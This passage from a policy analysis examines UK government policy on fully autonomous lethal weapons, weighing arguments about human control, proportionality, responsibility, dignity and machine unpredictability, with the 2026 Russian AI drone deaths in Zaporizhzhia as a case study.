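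It also objected on technical grounds that the committee's definition depends on what a system *can* do, regardless of the controls on it. A drone locked to fire only with an operator's approval might count as fully autonomous because its software could manage without the operator. This is a fair criticism of the committee's wording, but it does not show that every definition would fail, because a drafter could define weapons by how forces configure and use them.

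The diplomatic reason is harder to rebut, and it shows that the ministry chose to keep the boundary unclear. The ministry acknowledged the argument that definitions help policymaking but decided that the freedom to develop weapons mattered more.

The reply did explain the formula in more detail than the 2022 statement. What counts as "context-appropriate" depends on factors such as the system's purpose, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks of its behaviour and the applicable regulations. An engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. "Human involvement" means that authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does, at any point in its life. It includes testing and training before use, targeting procedures and parameter settings during use, and investigations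 and software updates afterwards.

On this account, both an engineer who sets a test threshold and an investigator who arrives after the strike are involved. This broad view has good support, since Ekelhof and others argue that control is spread across many people. But the Ministry of Defence did not state how much of the involvement must happen close to the attack, or whether a lot of involvement at the design stage can make up for none on the day of the attack.

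The reply also words the commitment in two ways. In one paragraph, meaningful human control "must always be considered" across a system's life, while in another the government commits to ensuring it. The first wording is weaker, because officials can consider human control and then decide against it. The second matches the rest of the policy, and the government agreed with the committee that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

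### Is the exclusion circular?

Also in 2024, the government told the UN that "fully autonomous" weapons are those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (May 2026) quotes the submission. Under this definition, the exclusion is a promise not to develop weapons that lack appropriate human involvement, and no government would say it plans to develop those.

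A rule like this can still work if there is an independent standard for its key word. A ban on unsafe cars, for example, is useful because inspectors have brake tests. Whether the UK rule works depends on whether British policy has a comparable standard for "appropriate".

If international law supplied the standard, the exclusion would only restate the UK's existing duty not to use weapons that it cannot use lawfully.

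The words about responsibility and accountability do not clarify much either. The government says that it will always establish who is responsible when British forces deploy weapons with AI in them. The ministry can meet this condition for any weapon by naming an officer, so the condition need not exclude any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why naming someone is not enough with an example in which commanders accepted responsibility for a weapon that poor training had led them to overestimate.

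The ethical principles in the 2022 statement are more substantive. They require the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of a system. The designated duty holder, who formally accepts the system's risks, should refuse it unless satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". A weapon could fail that test, but the duty holder belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon, and "commensurate" needs as much interpretation as "appropriate". JSP 936, the ministry's internal rules on dependable AI, sets out procedures for applying the principles.

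The exclusion is therefore circular as written, but on any reasonable reading it rules out any weapon that is released with no limits on its targets, area or time, or for which nobody is accountable. It is less clear whether it rules out weapons that have some limits. The table applies the three tests to the examples from the previous section. The answers are inferences from the wording, since the government has not ruled on these cases.

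| Weapon | Autonomous under the 2017 doctrine? | Fully autonomous under the Lords' definition? | Fully autonomous under current UK policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator approves each strike | No | No, unless its software could attack without approval | No |
| Ship's gun on automatic | No | Yes, if firing at missiles counts as lethal force | No |
| Loitering munition limited to 2 km by 2 km of desert for 20 minutes | No | Yes | Probably not |
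| Loitering munition searching 20 km by 20 km for six hours | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Weapon with no limits on target, area or time | Only if it understands intent | Yes | Yes |

The table also shows a practical problem with the Lords' definition that the government did not mention in its reply. The UK already has defensive systems that can fire automatically. If it had adopted the committee's wording, ministers might have had to stop saying that the UK possesses no fully autonomous weapons, admit that it has some, and explain why those were acceptable. That would have been awkward, but it would have told the public much more about what UK policy excludes.

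Ministers have worded the exclusion in different ways. In one undated parliamentary answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government disclaimed fully autonomous systems that operate "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". This sounds stricter because "intervention" suggests that somebody acts during the operation. But a commander who orders a launch is also part of the chain of command, so this wording might not exclude the munition in the fourth row either.

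### What ministers said in 2026

Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament on 4 February 2026 that any system used "in support of targeting" requires context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). This extended the 2022 requirement, which had applied to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, to software that only helps people choose targets.

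In April an MP asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard replied that the department does not compel companies outside their contracts. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) records him adding that the department "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. This is firmer than "no intention" and covers use as well as development, but context-appropriate human involvement is still undefined.

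Al Carns, then armed forces minister, took a different tone when he spoke to the Financial Times in May after a drone industry summit in Riga. He said he always insists that "there must be a human in the loop", but he also wanted "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping one there. He said some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He maintained that all of this was consistent with government policy and that the UK would stick to its rules.

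Carns has a good case on the wording, because the 2022 statement does not promise a human in the loop. It accepts parameter-setting as a form of control and expects some weapons to fire faster than people can react. A commander who sets tight limits and then lets a weapon operate alone has taken the human out of the loop without necessarily breaking the policy.

His reasoning fits less well. The government's list of contextual factors includes the nature of the threat, so the speed of an enemy missile can justify less supervision. But an enemy's lack of scruples does not make a British weapon more predictable or give its operator a better idea of who is in the target area. If adversaries' conduct were enough to make less human involvement "appropriate", the UK's standard would fall whenever an adversary lowered its own.

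The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, which would contradict the 2022 text's statement that there must be some. Press coverage tended to merge this with a separate proposal to remove a person's approval at the moment of attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), for example, reported that British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, although the 2022 statement contains no such requirement in those terms.

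In February, however, the government had begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying the rules needed updating for "the current era of threat".

### What the Defence Investment Plan contains

Keir Starmer's government published its spending plan for the armed forces on 30 June 2026. Four days later, MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter jet flights, published *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) on its website. The article reported that, under the plan, at least some future British weapons would make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. It attributes this to "one sentence" in the plan but does not quote that sentence.

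No such sentence appears in the 81 pages of the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) or in the UK Government press release on drones that accompanied the launch, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. The article may have combined the Plan with Carns's remarks from a month earlier. Either way, the Plan is not evidence that the government has authorised strikes without individual approval.

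The Plan does not repeat the formula of context-appropriate human involvement, though it funds many systems for which human involvement will be an issue. The ministry allocates more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. This includes £220 million for Project NYX, which is to supply up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030 to fly with Apache helicopters. Another £300 million starts a programme of autonomous jets, and at least £210 million goes to one-way attack drones. A new AI taskforce will work on swarms of uncrewed systems. The Plan does not specify who would approve an attack by any of these systems.

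The passage closest to the missing sentence concerns regulation. The new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon is to take a leading role on rules for autonomy and establish "a regulatory pathway for defence innovation". That might mean permission to test drones in civilian airspace or extend to the conditions for releasing weapons, but the ministry does not specify. It also promises a new strategic approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use. The ministry could use those documents to keep, tighten or loosen the 2022 formula.

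The Plan also applies the term "fully autonomous" to Proteus, a full-size uncrewed helicopter the UK already has. Leonardo designed it for missions that include hunting submarines. It first flew in January 2026 and has shown that it can "perceive its environment, make decisions, and act independently". The Plan does not describe Proteus as armed, so this does not contradict the claim that the UK has no fully autonomous *weapons*. If the navy fitted it with torpedoes, engineers could still be correct, in their sense of the term, to call the aircraft fully autonomous. Ministers could also be correct, in their sense, to say that it was not a fully autonomous weapon because an officer had set its patrol area.

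In the Plan's closing notes, the Ministry of Defence describes its investments as planned priorities, not binding commitments, and warns that it may change or cancel programmes. This limits what anyone can conclude from the Plan.

### The position under Burnham

John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary before the government published the Plan, and his successor, Dan Jarvis, wrote its foreword. By September, Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis and Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Drones, fighters, armored vehicles* (2026) reports that Starmer would not say on the day of the launch whether Burnham had approved the Plan. The government's website now labels the Plan as a publication of the previous administration, but the label does not withdraw it.

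In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe two military AI agreements from Burnham's first months in office. One, signed on 24 August, lets the UK train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The other, announced on 22 September, is a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the UK uses military AI, and warn that rapid investment without these safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

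On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents this as a principle for all nations to adopt. The principle covers AI in general, and applying it to weapons raises the same problem as the 2022 formula, because a minister could say that a crew retains control of a munition whose search area it chose six hours earlier. Burnham's government does not appear to have changed the formula, so in early December 2026 the 2022 statement and the 2024 reply remained the fullest accounts of what the UK excludes.

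### A policy that ministers can change

Ministers announced the exclusion in a policy statement and have repeated it in parliamentary answers and a submission to the UN. No Act of Parliament contains it, so they could withdraw or rewrite it without legislation or a vote. International law experts told the Financial Times that no UK commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could still put "significant pressure" on the legal frameworks that govern responsibility and the protection of civilians.

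The IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack would bind British forces even if ministers withdrew the policy. The government wrote in 2024 that its commitment to meaningful human control "derives from the UK's obligations under International Law", and it asserted in the 2022 annex that weapons without such human involvement could not comply with IHL. A minister who openly dropped the exclusion would have to explain why that legal view had been wrong or no longer applied.

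UK policy sets no published minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so officials could approve a larger search area, a longer flight or a broader set of targets and describe each as suited to its context. The UK could then field weapons it would have refused in 2022, without openly dropping the policy or changing its wording.

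## Why exclude fully autonomous lethal weapons, and do the reasons hold?

Whether officials should stretch the word "appropriate" in that way depends on what the exclusion is for. The British government has given four reasons for it: compliance with the law, human responsibility, public trust and the values of the armed forces. Scholars and campaigners also give the first two, though they understand responsibility differently. They add arguments about dignity, unpredictable machines and accidental escalation.

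### The government's reasons

The legal reason has the widest reach because it derives the exclusion from rules that bind every country. The 2022 annex states that weapons without appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the principles of IHL, and the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, sent in 2024, adds that "No state should develop or deploy such systems". But those rules do not mention human control. Tsvetelina Van Benthem, a researcher in international law at Oxford, told the Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that the law contains specific duties and may contain no overarching requirement of human control. The government therefore has to show that a machine acting alone could not meet those duties.

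The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that nobody can remove responsibility, "irrespective of the level of AI or autonomy in a system". Taken literally, this gives no reason to avoid autonomy, because someone would still be responsible however autonomous the system was. The 2024 submission treats the claim as a statement about law, which makes more sense. On this reading, states answer for unlawful attacks, commanders answer for their orders, and neither can pass the blame to a machine. Scholars worry that this rule may place the blame on someone who does not deserve it.

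Public trust is a more practical reason. The Ministry of Defence warned in 2022 that if it ignored concerns about AI it would "risk losing public consent" and might encourage irresponsible behaviour elsewhere. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) again names public trust as an aim, and the United Kingdom told the UN in 2025 that its ethical principles are meant to "cultivate trust". The Lords committee wanted the government to go further and win "public confidence and democratic endorsement", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The ministry replied that it does not usually consult or poll the public, though it draws on other people's research. It is therefore partly guessing at what the public would accept. Opinion can also change, and voters might want more autonomy in weapons after a drone attack on a British city.

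The appeal to values does not depend on opinion or on what enemies do. In June 2025 an MP reminded ministers that the government's own defence review expected competitors to ignore common ethical standards. The minister replied that the UK would keep to its legal obligations and "the values of the society that we serve", according to Westminster Brief. The annex likewise says that fully autonomous weapons would fall short of British "values and standards", but it does not explain which value an accurate and lawful autonomous weapon would violate. An argument from dignity could provide that explanation, but the annex does not make one.

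### Does proportionality need a person?

The proportionality rule requires an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If a machine cannot do this, a weapon that selects its own targets can attack lawfully only if a person has already done the weighing. Almost everyone accepts the rule, so the dispute is about whether a machine can apply it.

Christian Enemark told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that only humans can judge proportionality, and that the idea of a machine doing so is arguably "philosophical nonsense". Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, replied that other people think a silicon chip could do anything a human can, and neither man persuaded the other.

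Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on the military's Project Maven, gave the committee a more practical argument. Judging proportionality requires knowing what an attack is worth to the wider campaign, and a weapon has only its view of the ground. Suppose a tank stands beside a farmhouse with a family inside. Destroying the tank might matter a great deal on the morning of an enemy breakthrough and hardly at all the next day, after the front has moved, but the weapon's camera would show the same picture on both days.

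Nolan's argument has held up despite large advances in AI since 2023, and it may outlast Enemark's. A large model at headquarters, given the commander's plans, could now plausibly produce a reasoned estimate of an attack's military value. But a munition that has lost its radio link cannot receive new plans, however capable its software is. Forces most want autonomy when communications fail, which is also when the weapon's information about the campaign starts to go out of date.

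The best reply is that the commander can make the judgement beforehand. For the munition confined to a small patch of desert in the earlier example, the expected civilian harm is close to zero and will stay that way. Nolan objected that commanders could not possibly anticipate the effects of an attack whose exact time, place and target they do not control. This may be impossible across 400 square kilometres of farmland, but it is manageable in a small, empty area. The argument therefore supports excluding weapons sent to places where the balance could change before they strike, but not tightly limited ones.

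General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of the UK's Joint Forces Command, went further when he spoke to the committee a week before Nolan. He agreed that lawful use then required human control, but only because machines might make mistakes. He could imagine a weapon that always identified the target correctly, chose suitable means and struck within the law, and he said an attack by such a weapon would not be unlawful just because no human controlled it. If Deverell is right, the legal reason for the exclusion weakens as the machines improve.

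### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave this argument its best-known form in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A weapon that chooses its own targets may kill people whom its programmers did not mean it to kill and whose deaths its commander could not foresee or prevent.
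3. It is unfair to blame people for what they neither intended nor controlled, and pointless to blame a machine, which cannot suffer punishment.
4. So nobody can fairly bear responsibility for those deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, described the same gap to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). In her account, holding someone responsible means tracing an outcome back to that person's intention. This is hard when a system's behaviour is difficult to predict, and harder still when many engineers have worked on the system and the team has changed over the years.

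Critics can attack the second and third premises together. Under the tracing condition described earlier, a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon can fairly be blamed. Sparrow's argument works best for a machine far more independent than current munitions, one that surprises even people who took every reasonable care. When a weapon has a fixed target profile and a time limit, most surprises will have a human cause, such as a poor test or a careless launch.

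Van Benthem also replied that states can be held responsible. A state is responsible when it breaks its obligations, and for many of these nobody has to prove intent or recklessness. Other states can respond with legal claims, countermeasures or publicity. Deverell pointed out that these tools cannot guarantee compliance. They also do not answer Sparrow's first premise, because sanctions on a country do not identify a person who did wrong. Criminal law may not identify one either. Van Benthem said it remains unclear whether recklessness is enough to breach the ban on attacking civilians, so a commander who was careless with an autonomous weapon might escape punishment.

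According to these replies, an organisation can create the gap, as in the earlier case of the poorly trained commanders, or avoid it by training operators properly and keeping the weapon within limits they can judge. The argument is therefore a good reason to impose strict conditions on use, but it does not by itself justify banning every weapon that selects targets.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Peter Asaro both argued that killing by machine wrongs the victim even if the machine makes no mistake. They held that anyone who may be killed is owed a decision by another person, who can grasp what a life is worth and might show mercy. A machine can do neither, so handing it the decision treats the victim as an object to process.

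Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explained to the committee how such processing can work. A simple classifier turns an image into points on a graph and uses a mathematical boundary to separate one class from another. The object gets the label with the highest score. In her example, the software labelled a picture of a cat as a dog. The calculation would have been the same if the labels had been "aircraft carrier" and "woodlouse".

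Verity Coyle of Amnesty International linked dignity to law at the committee's April hearing by citing the Martens clause, a long-standing provision under which the principles of humanity protect people even where no treaty rule applies.

Unlike the legal argument, the dignity argument does not weaken as the technology improves. But war has long involved killing people whom nobody considered individually. A gunner who shells map coordinates never sees the soldiers in the trench. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, most use of artillery violates it, as does most use of autonomous weapons. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner at least decided to kill whoever was in that trench. But a commander who sends an autonomous munition after enemy armour has also decided that the crews may die.

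A second objection to the dignity argument is that excluding autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed five civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed ten. Those who hold that dignity rules the weapon out must accept the extra five deaths, or say how many extra deaths would change their view.

The dignity argument is most convincing for a weapon that identifies individual people as targets, for instance by how they look or move, because the machine's classification of a person is then the immediate reason for that person's death. When the software classifies a tank, the people inside die because they are crewing a military object, and the dignity objection is much closer to one that could be made against a landmine or a shell.

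### Unpredictable machine vision

Software trained on examples tends to be reliable only in conditions that resemble its training. Conditions in war rarely match those in testing, and the enemy has good reason to make them differ. A commander cannot responsibly launch a weapon without a fair idea of what it will hit. Forces therefore should not let machine vision choose targets in conditions where they have not tested it.

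Taddeo traced the unpredictability to the models themselves, unforeseen surroundings and deliberate manipulation. An attacker might alter a system's behaviour just enough to benefit, but too little for its owner to notice in time. She thought these problems were intrinsic to the technology, so learning more about a system would not remove them. Yusef added that laboratory tests can miss flaws that later show up in the field, like that of the wolf and husky classifier. Nolan said that few sizeable military datasets exist and that combat data is especially hard to collect.

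Even simple automation can go wrong in this way. Nolan told the committee a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about two navy pilots practising while delivering aircraft to another base. One selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected an obstruction in front of that tube, switched to another and launched a live missile. The software did what its designers had intended for combat, but it did not detect that this was an exercise.

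The usual reply is that people make mistakes too. When Lord Sarfraz told Yusef that he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat, she answered, "I assume you did not shoot it." Deverell argued more seriously that we often compare a new technology with perfection instead of with what happens now. Engineers can also reduce the problem. The UK's agreement to access Ukrainian battlefield data should ease the shortage Nolan described, though pictures of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields will be less useful against another enemy elsewhere.

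Taddeo suggested keeping a copy of each system under controlled conditions and raising an alarm if the one in the field starts to behave differently from the copy. She admitted that the alarm would come too late for a weapon nobody can recall, though it could protect the next launch.

However, average error rates do not show whether errors happen together. A software flaw is present in every copy, whereas other soldiers usually do not repeat one soldier's mistake. Suppose a fleet of munitions picks the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks, against 2 per cent for soldiers. It might reach that average by working perfectly on most days and getting half its attacks wrong on the one day in fifty when snow covers the ground. A force might discover this only after hundreds of launches. Before relying on such a weapon, it needs to know when errors happen as well as how often.

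### Escalation by accident

Suppose two hostile navies each have systems that respond to attacks automatically. A drone strays too close to one ship, and the ship shoots it down. The other side's system detects the gunfire and launches a missile at its source, and the first ship's system launches one back. Both ships may be on fire before either captain understands what happened, even though each system followed its rules.

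Enemark warned the committee about hostilities that begin or grow "at AI speed", when nobody can control them. Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, raised the related problem that separately built systems may interact in ways nobody anticipated. Opposing sides cannot test these interactions in advance because they will not share their software with each other. Nolan noted that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as more components interact.

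None of them described a conflict that had started in this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems would behave. It also depends on the weapons being allowed to strike back. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles cannot hit the ship that launched them, so a navy could automate interception and still require an officer to order any attack on the enemy. This precaution works even if only one side adopts it, because the exchange pauses when that side's officer has to decide whether to attack.

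### The case for relaxing the rule

The argument from speed is that human approval can be too slow for defence. If 60 attack drones approached a base at 50 metres a second and the base's sensors detected them five kilometres away, the defenders would have 100 seconds. An operator who needed five seconds to check and approve each shot could deal with 20 drones, and the other 40 would get through. Requiring individual approval would therefore lead to the deaths of people the base exists to protect. In 2023 Deverell thought that autonomous weapons in strategically important numbers were still some way off. Three years later Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones that choose targets, and the Defence Investment Plan funds work on swarms.

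The argument succeeds for defence, but current policy already allows for it. An officer can approve fire against the whole wave, or switch a gun to automatic for as long as the attack lasts. According to the 2022 statement, AI can deliver speed and accuracy without taking on "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

Speed is a weaker reason to let machines choose targets in an attack. Nolan pointed out that a commander facing a tank column would often prefer to wait until the column entered a ravine. Some targets appear only briefly, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away, but a person with a working link to the weapon may need only seconds to approve the strike.

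The radio link between a remotely controlled drone and its operator is the weak point, because an enemy can jam it. If the rules require live approval, a jammed drone is useless, and the force must either send more drones or move its operators closer to danger. A drone that can finish its mission alone keeps working. This is the hardest argument for defenders of strict control to answer, since the enemy decides when the link fails.

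Supporters of a looser rule also argue that Britain's adversaries will field these weapons whatever Britain does. If the weapons win battles, they say, a government that refuses them puts its own soldiers and citizens at risk for a standard the other side ignores. The Ministry of Defence accepts the first claim, writing that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible". Carns used similar reasoning in May, and Computer Weekly reported that some peers wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead.

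Taddeo told the committee that countries which disregard human rights should not set the standard for those that respect them. She said we still lock our doors even though the police rarely catch burglars. Blanchard saw no military advantage in a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians. Van Benthem thought national limits might even help, because armed forces need predictable weapons to protect their own troops.

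These replies are more convincing about crude weapons than about good ones. An enemy that does not care about civilians may gain a lot from cheap drones that hit the wrong things fairly often. A precise autonomous weapon, used lawfully, could also give the UK a real advantage, but the exclusion might forbid it. Deverell said the issue was how large the disadvantage would be, but he gave no figure. The UK could also respond to an enemy's autonomous weapons without copying them. The best defence against a swarm of autonomous attack drones may be a large number of automatic interceptors, which British policy permits.

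The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the moral case for autonomy. He argues that fear makes soldiers shoot too soon and anger leads some to take revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it first. It can also combine readings from more sensors than a person could follow. If such machines would break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

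The government accepts a milder version of this. Its 2024 submission says that autonomous systems could make decisions timelier and better supported by evidence, and so protect civilians better. The 2022 statement says that in some cases "it might be unethical not to use AI". Deverell compared weapons to driverless cars, which he said might become much safer than human drivers, though people rightly hold them to a very high standard first.

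Enemark answered that such arguments depend on predictions about how well the machines will perform. He added that IHL and military ethics arguably exist to keep people in charge of force and answerable for it, as well as to reduce harm. Arkin's claim is conditional, and testing the condition would require comparing the machines' error rates in real combat, against an enemy who adapts, with those of soldiers doing the same job.

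Human performance so far is not very reassuring. Cole and Wilkinson mention an American strike on a school in Iran in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target and the people checking it missed the error.

Much of what Arkin wants is possible without letting a machine choose targets. Drone operators many miles away have no reason to fear for their lives either. Software could also watch for civilians and block a strike that a person has ordered, which would add a safeguard without removing the human decision. His remaining argument concerns weapons that have lost contact with their operators, so it depends on how often jamming really makes it necessary to let the weapon choose.

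### What Ukraine shows

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently forces in the war had used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack. The operator chooses a target, and the software locks on and guides the drone to it, a method called autonomous terminal guidance. This answers much of the argument from jamming, because if the link fails on the final approach, the drone still completes an attack that a person chose moments before. The operator can no longer call it off, but the situation has had little time to change.

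Terminal guidance does not help if jamming begins before the operator can see a target. A force can then accept the loss of the drone or let it select a target itself. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will replace human targeting completely. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's dilemma as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics.

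Both countries have started to test the second option. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests when it published its account in August.

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the AI-controlled drone to the station, and its software then picked a target by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded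 close by without reaching them.

Ukrainian officials and drone specialists base their account on wreckage. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones contained small Nvidia computers of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of object it would attack.

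The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of an ordinary cruise missile. The code is much better evidence that the drone selected its target, but it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article did not show the one that killed the three civilians.

Claims about the first killing by an autonomous weapon have been unreliable before. Blanchard told the Lords committee that a UN report had identified the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as the first autonomous weapon in use, although it was unclear whether anyone had switched on its autonomous mode. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower claim about the July deaths, calling them the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians.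 *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

Cole and Wilkinson overstate the weapon's autonomy when they describe it as having "no human involvement". If the Ukrainian account is correct, people chose the petrol station and decided that the software should look for propane tanks. Under the UK's 2022 text, those choices could count as control through operational parameters. British officials could therefore argue that the drone, which the press called fully autonomous, was not so in their sense. The attack might still have been unlawful, since a petrol station is normally a civilian object.

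The case supports some of the arguments better than others. It shows little sign of a responsibility gap, because whoever sent explosives to a petrol station in a city could easily foresee civilian deaths. The drone behaved in a way its makers had not intended, which fits the argument from unpredictability. But the fault seems to have been in its steering, and the drone might have killed more people if it had worked properly and blown up the propane tanks.

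The case also strengthens the premise that adversaries will not hold back. Nvidia says it does not sell the computers in Russia, but resellers offer them widely and the company cannot track each one. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same model in a new Russian cruise missile.

### Weapons against people and weapons against missiles

At the committee's hearing, Lord Hamilton asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects Royal Navy ships. When he pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a person in it, she said she would ban the system if it targeted humans. Later in the session she said she had misspoken and would regulate Phalanx rather than ban it, because it works within narrow limits of time and space, its crew can switch it off, and it does not learn during use. Nolan, who has worked with the same campaign, told the committee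 that the campaign was not asking anyone to give up missile defences.

Hamilton had found a real difficulty, though. Some arguments against autonomous weapons depend on what the software looks for, and others on who might die. The table shows how far each argument applies.

| Argument | Weapon that seeks out people | Weapon that seeks out military vehicles | Gun that shoots down missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
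| Proportionality needs a person | Applies strongly | Applies where civilians may be nearby | Applies little at sea, more over a city |
| Responsibility gap | Applies if users cannot foresee who will die | Applies over large areas and long periods | Applies little, since the crew choose when to switch it on |
| Dignity | Applies strongly | Disputed, since the crew die too | Does not apply unless it hits a crewed aircraft |
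| Unpredictability | Applies strongly | Applies, especially if civilian vehicles look similar | Applies if friendly aircraft may be nearby |
| Accidental escalation | Applies if it can attack without an order | Applies if it can attack without an order | Applies little, since it does not strike back |

Of the arguments for excluding these weapons, unpredictability applies most clearly to defensive systems. Nolan cited cases in which the Patriot air-defence system struck friendly forces, but she warned against drawing general lessons from such systems. Their operators are usually in the same place as the weapon and, as she put it, can look out of the window, whereas nobody is beside a drone that roams in search of targets.

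People are the hardest targets for a machine to judge. Yusef noted that they move and change shape, unlike a large piece of metal, and that even airport scanners struggle with them. A person's legal status can also change in a moment, when a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A tank's crew may also surrender, but nobody has to work out from the tank's behaviour whether it is a military object.

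British policy does not distinguish between these kinds of target. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows officials to treat them differently, but they do not have to. The arguments support a more specific rule that would allow automatic missile defences with a crew present, allow weapons to select military vehicles only within small areas and short periods, and ban weapons that select people. This would preserve the defences for which the argument from speed is strongest and rule out some weapons that the current wording might permit.

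## Where does decision support end and an autonomous weapon begin?

A ban on weapons that select people would not affect most of the targeting AI that British forces are buying, because that software has no weapon attached. It finds vehicles in images, ranks them and suggests which gun should fire. Ministers can call this software decision support as long as an officer approves each strike, and the policy against fully autonomous weapons then seems not to apply. Whether they are right depends on what the officer's approval adds.

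### Two tests

Under the formal test, software is decision support if a person decides to attack the particular target after the software has identified it and before the weapon fires. Without that decision, the sensors, software and weapon together make up an autonomous weapon. The most widely cited official definition, in a US Department of Defense directive updated in 2023, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues report that other countries have adopted similar definitions, but that there is still no universally accepted benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

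Setting limits in advance does not count as a decision under this test. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the Lords inquiry describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, track and strike "prespecified target profiles" within parameters that people have set. Tightening those parameters therefore does not turn the ship's gun or the loitering munition into decision support.

The formal test is easy to apply because an inspector can check whether the gun will fire without anyone pressing a button. But it doesn't assess what the person pressing the button knew.

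The functional test is whether that person adds judgement beyond what the machine has already decided. Suppose an officer sees a symbol marked "tank", the name of a gun and an "approve" button. If the officer would approve whatever symbol appeared, the software has chosen the target and the officer has only added a delay. To pass the test, the officer needs some independent basis for reaching a different answer, such as having watched the video or knowing that a friendly unit is at that location. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, applied to a single decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes the worry that time pressure and complexity may make oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice".

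The functional test has to cover everyone in the chain, and an attack fails it only if none of them judged that the target was a target. An artillery crew that fires on coordinates from a forward observer adds no judgement of its own about the target, but nobody calls the observer and the gun an autonomous weapon, because the observer looked at the target and made that judgement. The person who made it can be hard to find. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in targeting as spread over many places and networked systems.

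A system can pass either test and fail the other. A rushed approval passes the formal test but may fail the functional one. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that one system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and ten officers sharing the work would have 36 seconds.

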